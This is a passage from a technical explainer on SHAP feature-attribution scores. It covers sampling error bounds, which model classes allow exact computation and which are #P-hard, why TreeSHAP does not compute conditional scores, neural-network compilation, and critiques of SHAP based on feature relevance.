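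For dtr in the conference example, suppose that only na comes before dtr and that the random paper has fg = 1, dtr = 1, nf = 0 and na = 0. After na is set to 1, the classifier accepts the paper. After dtr is then set to 0, it rejects the paper, so the draw is −1. A draw for dtr is never +1, because setting dtr to 0 never turns a rejection into an acceptance. The draw is −1 with probability 9/64 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is −9/64, which matches the score.

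*Hoeffding's inequality* bounds how far the average of independent, bounded draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, applied it to Shapley values in general. If the draws span a range r, then r² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) of them suffice for an additive error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here r = 2, so the number is

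(2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 74,000 draws, or 148,000 runs of the classifier, however many features it has. If we set δ to 0.05/50, about 152,000 draws per feature are enough to get the scores of 50 features all within 0.01, still with 95% confidence. Maleki and colleagues point out that one can reuse each random order for all the features. Each order then takes 51 runs, for a total of about 7.8 million.

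*The Importance of Parameters in Database Queries* (2024) gives such a guarantee for SHAP scores specifically, where the features are the parameters of a database query. The guarantee also covers correlated parameters if one can efficiently sample the unknown parameters given the known ones.

Sampling is compatible with the hardness theorems because the scores in those proofs can be extremely small. For example, a graph with 30 nodes whose largest clique has nine gives a score below 2^(−10,000) after the copying step. An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 can't distinguish that score from zero, but an estimate with a relative error of 50% would have to get its order of magnitude right.

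*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) explains that sampling can achieve a relative error if ε in the bound is replaced with ε times the score. The number of draws is then proportional to the inverse square of the score. At 95% confidence and a relative error of 10%, estimating the score of dtr takes about 37,000 draws, and estimating a score of 0.001 takes about 740 million.

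*The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) describes a "gap property" of many database queries, meaning that the Shapley value of a fact is either zero or at least one over a polynomial in the size of the database. Because of this gap, additive sampling yields an FPRAS. SHAP scores have no such gap in general, even for monotone formulas with two features per term.

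Relative error is open to dispute as a standard. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) argues that this standard is unreasonable for Shapley values in general, because it requires distinguishing a game in which every set is worth zero from one in which a single hidden set has a nonzero value. A user who wants to know what drove a decision will seldom care about a score of 2^(−10,000). But an additive error of 0.01 can also be too large. If 200 features contribute equally to a total of 1, each scores 0.005. An error of 0.001 would be small enough, but it would require about 7.4 million draws per feature.

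Sampling can also rank features whose scores are well apart, since the order is right whenever the error in each estimate is less than half the gap. In the example, nf and dtr differ by 3/8, so about 250 draws for each are enough to rank them with 95% confidence. fg and nf differ by only 1/8, so ranking them takes about 2,250 draws each. Sampling cannot establish that nf and na are exactly tied, however many draws are used.

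### Assumptions and open questions

The hardness results depend on unproven assumptions. Those on approximation and comparison assume that NP differs from RP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because RP contains P.

Arenas and colleagues leave open whether some natural class of classifiers has SHAP scores that are hard to compute exactly but easy to compare or to approximate with an FPRAS. DNF formulas were the obvious candidate because approximate counting works well for them.

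Arenas and colleagues also ask what happens under *empirical distributions*, which give probability only to the entities in a data set. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact computation is intractable in general under these distributions, but nobody had determined whether SHAP scores for DNF formulas, or even monotone ones, have an FPRAS, which would bound the relative error. The additive guarantee from *The Importance of Parameters in Database Queries* does carry over for an entity in the data set, because we can draw the unknown features by picking a random row that agrees with the entity on S.

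## What do the results mean for people who use SHAP?

Exact SHAP scores can be computed quickly for some common models but not for others that look just as simple. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, the scores can be computed quickly exactly when the model's average output can. They used this result to sort common models into the two groups. The table follows their list and adds two cases, log-odds and majority votes, that the same reasoning settles.

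| Model and the output to explain | Exact scores with independent features |
|---|---|
| linear regression | polynomial time |
| decision or regression tree | polynomial time |
| forest or boosted trees, outputs added or averaged | polynomial time |
| logistic regression, log-odds | polynomial time |
| logistic regression, probability | #P-hard |
| naive Bayes classifier, probability | #P-hard |
| neural network with sigmoid neurons | #P-hard |
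| forest, majority vote | #P-hard |

In linear regression, learning the value of x changes the expected output by the same amount whatever else we know. The SHAP score of x is therefore its weight times e(x) minus the mean of x, with the subtraction done first. In a tree, every entity follows exactly one path, so the average output is each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf, summed over all leaves.

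Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, the log-odds, and converts it to a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that averaging this probability is #P-hard even under the uniform distribution. Their proof starts from *number partitioning*, the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums, because counting its solutions is #P-hard.

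Suppose a model's weights are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, each multiplied by the same huge factor. Its intercept is chosen so that the output is almost 1 if the selected numbers sum to more than 3, half the total of all three, and almost 0 otherwise. If no selection summed to exactly 3, then for every selection, either it or its complement would sum to more than 3, and the average output would be about 1/2. But {3} and {1, 2} both sum to 3, so the average is only about 3/8. The number of selections that sum to exactly 3 can be calculated from this shortfall.

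A user can avoid this problem by explaining the log-odds, which are a linear function of the features, but the scores then add up to a difference in log-odds, which is harder to interpret than a difference in probability. Users of boosted trees that add up log-odds face the same choice.

### Averages and votes

How hard it is to compute a random forest's SHAP scores depends on how the forest combines its trees. If it averages their outputs, its SHAP scores are the averages of the trees' scores, because the SHAP formula is linear in the model. Averaging the scores doesn't work for a majority vote, because the vote applies a threshold to the sum of the trees' outputs, which is not a linear operation.

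Suppose three trees each test one feature (fg, dtr and nf), and each feature is 1 with probability 1/2. If the forest averages their outputs, learning that fg = 1 always raises the expected output by 1/6. If it uses a majority vote, learning that fg = 1 raises the expected output by 1/2 when we know that the other two trees disagree, and doesn't change it when we know that they agree.

Computing SHAP scores for voting forests is #P-hard because these forests can express any formula that is an AND of clauses. Each of the k clauses, such as (a OR b), gets its own small tree, and another k − 1 trees always reject. A majority of the 2k − 1 trees accepts exactly when all k clauses are true, so anyone who could compute the forest's SHAP scores could count the formula's satisfying assignments.

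*Additive Models Explained* finds the same split in generalized additive models, which add up one function per feature. When the model outputs the sum itself, exact scores take polynomial time if each feature has a short fixed list of values. The same is true if the functions are splines (piecewise polynomials), even when the features are continuous. When a threshold turns the sum into a yes or no, computing exact scores becomes #P-complete. Rounding the coefficients helps if the features have short lists of values, because a program can then track every total the sum might reach. The resulting scores are exact for the rounded model.

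The same work lists SHAP scores as hard to compute for tree ensembles even when the output is a number. That can't apply to ensembles that add their trees' outputs, because their SHAP scores are the sums of the individual trees' scores.

Rankings follow a similar pattern. Standke and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, ask how much the weight of each column contributes to the order of the rows, for example when a website ranks universities by a weighted sum of marks. One way to measure the effect of different weights is to count the pairs of rows that swap places. The expected number of swaps is a sum of probabilities, one per pair, and exact scores can be computed in polynomial time if the numbers in the table are small integers. If the effect is instead the largest distance any row moves, computing exact scores is #P-hard. In both cases, sampling can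 approximate the scores to within an additive error.

Switching to a different score rarely helps. Barceló and colleagues consider scores whose weights depend only on the size of S. If such a score gives the empty set a positive weight, an efficient way to compute the score would also give an efficient way to compute expected values. Banzhaf values are therefore intractable for the same models as SHAP scores. A score that uses only the case where all other features are known avoids this problem, because it requires only the model's outputs on e and on entities that differ from e in x. In the conference example, that score would be zero for dtr.

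Arenas and colleagues cover features with finitely many values and leave the question open for continuous ones. This gap matters little for trees, because a tree only compares a continuous feature such as age with a finite number of thresholds. We can therefore replace each age with the interval it falls into without changing any score.

### When features depend on one another

All these positive results assume independent features. Without independence, computing SHAP scores can be intractable even for a model that simply returns one of its features.

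Suppose the model returns x₀. If the features are independent, the score of x₀ is e(x₀) minus the mean of x₀, and every other feature scores zero. Suppose instead that the data follow a *naive Bayes* distribution, in which the other features depend on x₀ but are independent of one another once x₀ is known. Each of them carries information about x₀, and φ(S) is the probability that x₀ = 1 given the features in S. This probability is a logistic function of a sum over S, so the number partitioning problem arises again. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the score of x₀ exceeds a given threshold.

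Exact SHAP scores are also #P-hard to compute when the data set itself is the distribution, even for models that return a single feature. One pass over the rows gives the average output of any model, but SHAP scores depend on 2ⁿ feature sets S, and each may pick out a different group of matching rows.

Changing the definition of the score can fix this, but simplifying the model can't. The *marginal* (or interventional) score draws the unknown features from the whole population, whereas the usual, *conditional* score draws them only from entities that share the known values.

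In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that exact marginal scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles under a wide range of distributions with dependent features, including those given by data sets. They rewrite both the model and the distribution as *tensor trains*, which are chains of small arrays that multiply together to give a value. Different parts of a chain can be multiplied at the same time, so with enough processors the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size.

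Marginal scores depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. When features are correlated, users therefore have to choose between a score that accounts for the correlations but is hard to compute and a marginal score, which ignores them but is often easy to compute.

### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Scott Lundberg and his co-authors published for tree models, shows how easy it is to confuse the two scores. They claimed that it computes exact conditional scores in polynomial time. To find φ(S), it walks down the tree, following the entity's branch when a node tests a known feature and averaging both branches when the feature is unknown. The average weights each branch by the number of training rows that reached it.

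Those weights don't account for how the unknown features depend on the known ones. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with two binary features and six rows: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. Suppose the model returns x₁ and we know only that x₂ = 0. Three rows match, and one of them has x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1/3. A tree that tests x₁ first sends three rows down each branch, so TreeSHAP returns 1/2.

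For the entity (0, 0), the correct conditional scores are −5/12 for x₁ and −1/12 for x₂, while TreeSHAP gives −1/2 and 0. TreeSHAP would give the correct scores for an equivalent tree that tests x₂ first. So its output can depend on the order of the tests even when the data and the model's predictions stay the same.

A polynomial-time repair of TreeSHAP is unlikely. The problem it was designed to solve is #P-hard, because any data set can be encoded in a tree of roughly the same size. Arenas and colleagues proved a precise version of the polynomial-time claim for decision trees, but in a different setting, where the features are independent.

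As of 2025, the tree explainer in the SHAP library offered the path-following method described above and an interventional mode that computes marginal scores against a background data set. Neither gives conditional scores in general. Users who report TreeSHAP values should therefore say which mode and background data they used.

### Compiling a neural network

Someone who needs exact scores for a hard model can try to translate the model into a tractable circuit first. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers via Knowledge Compilation* (Bertossi and León, 2023) does this for a small *binarized* neural network, in which every input, weight and neuron output takes one of two values.

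They used data on 20,640 blocks of houses from the 1990 California census. The network predicts whether a block's median house value is above average. Its 13 binary inputs record, for example, whether the median income is above average and whether the block is near the ocean. The network has one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron.

A neuron of this kind fires when enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights. For example, a neuron with weights −1, −1 and +1 and a bias of 0.16 fires when at least two of its three inputs match. Bertossi and León turned each neuron into a logical formula and combined the formulas, layer by layer, into a single AND of 2,391 clauses. They compiled this combined formula into a *sentential decision diagram*, a relative of the OBDD, and then into a tractable circuit with 18,671 nodes. Building the clauses took 1.3 hours, and the remaining steps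 took less than a second.

With the circuit, computing all 13 scores for 100 entities under the uniform distribution took 4.2 minutes. Applying the SHAP formula to the network as a black box took 7.7 hours and gave the same scores. The circuit was about 110 times as fast, or between five and six times as fast if we include the time taken to compile it. With compilation included, the circuit took less total time than the black-box method after about 17 entities.

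But the black-box baseline was weak. Thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 entities, and Bertossi and León had already computed the network's output for all of them. From a table of these outputs, one can compute φ(S) for every S by going through the features one at a time. For each pair of entries that differ only in the current feature, one keeps the entry that agrees with e and replaces the other with the average of the two. That takes 13 × 4,096 = 53,248 averages per entity, which a laptop can do in well under a second, while the circuit took about 2.5 seconds. The experiment shows that the algorithm works on a compiled network, but compilation can only have an advantage over this method when there are many more features and the table becomes too large to store.

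Compilation may also fail at that point. Building the clauses can take exponential time, and the next step can take time exponential in the *treewidth* of the formula, which measures how far the links between its variables are from forming a tree. The treewidth here was 12, the maximum for 13 variables, because every hidden neuron is connected to every input.

Marzouk and colleagues show that exact scores are easier to compute for binarized networks that are narrow. Keeping a network shallow doesn't help, because the scores are already hard to compute with a single hidden layer. The method for narrow networks takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial, where W is the width of the network and R is the number of matching inputs that a neuron needs to fire. If R = 7, the first factor is only 343 when W = 3, but almost 10¹¹ when W = 13, the width of the housing network.

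### Are exact scores good explanations?

Even an exact SHAP score can mislead a user who misunderstands what it measures. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that SHAP scores are fundamentally flawed because they can give weight to features that a decision does not need.

Marques-Silva and Huang's argument uses *minimal sufficient reasons*. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in e guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break this guarantee. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

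For the earlier example of a paper with fg = 1, dtr = 0, nf = 1 and na = 1, fixing fg, nf and na guarantees acceptance whatever the value of dtr, and we cannot drop any of the three. Every other sufficient set contains these three features, so dtr is irrelevant, yet its SHAP score is −9/64.

An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score in absolute value. In Marques-Silva and Huang's main example, a classifier with four binary features accepts an entity when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. It rejects the entity with all zeros, and the zeros of x₂, x₃ and x₄ alone guarantee this, so x₁ is irrelevant. But x₁ scores 11/64, or 33/192, while the other three features score −23/192 each.

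Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four binary features, on all 16 entities each. For 99.7% of the classifiers, some irrelevant feature has a nonzero score on at least one entity. For 62%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in absolute value on at least one entity, and for 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranks first on at least one. These percentages make the problem look more frequent than it is, because a single entity is enough for a classifier to count. Across all pairs of a classifier and an entity, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% and ranks first in about 0.16%. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that a learning algorithm would not normally produce.

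SHAP scores can be defended on the grounds that they measure an average effect, while relevance is about guarantees. If all we know about a paper is that it lacks deep theory, its chance of acceptance falls from 5/16 to 1/8, and the negative score of dtr correctly reflects this. In the second example, x₁ = 0 raises the chance of acceptance from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive score is right even though the classifier rejects the entity.

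Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate part of this reply. They say that the sign of the score doesn't justify it, because x₁ plays no role in producing or changing the rejection. In 11.7% of the classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

The objection applies most strongly to a common way of reading the scores. The other three values determined the decision, so an author who sees −9/64 for dtr would be wrong to conclude that the missing theory put the decision at some risk, or that different theory would have changed it. But this doesn't show that the score itself is flawed. The Shapley conditions guarantee a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output, and dtr changes it for many sets S.

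Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that the score goes wrong because it counts sets of features that should be excluded, and they leave open how to repair it. One simple repair is to change the game so that a set S has value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value in this game is positive if the feature is relevant and zero if it is irrelevant. For the conference paper, fg, nf and na would each score 1/3 and dtr would score 0.

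This repair discards information, because the author no longer learns from it that deep theory usually helps. It also needs a new algorithm. The method for tractable circuits adds and multiplies average outputs, and we can't tell from an average over many sets S which of them guarantee the decision. For DNF formulas, even checking whether the empty set is sufficient for acceptance is intractable unless P = NP, because it means checking whether the formula is always true.
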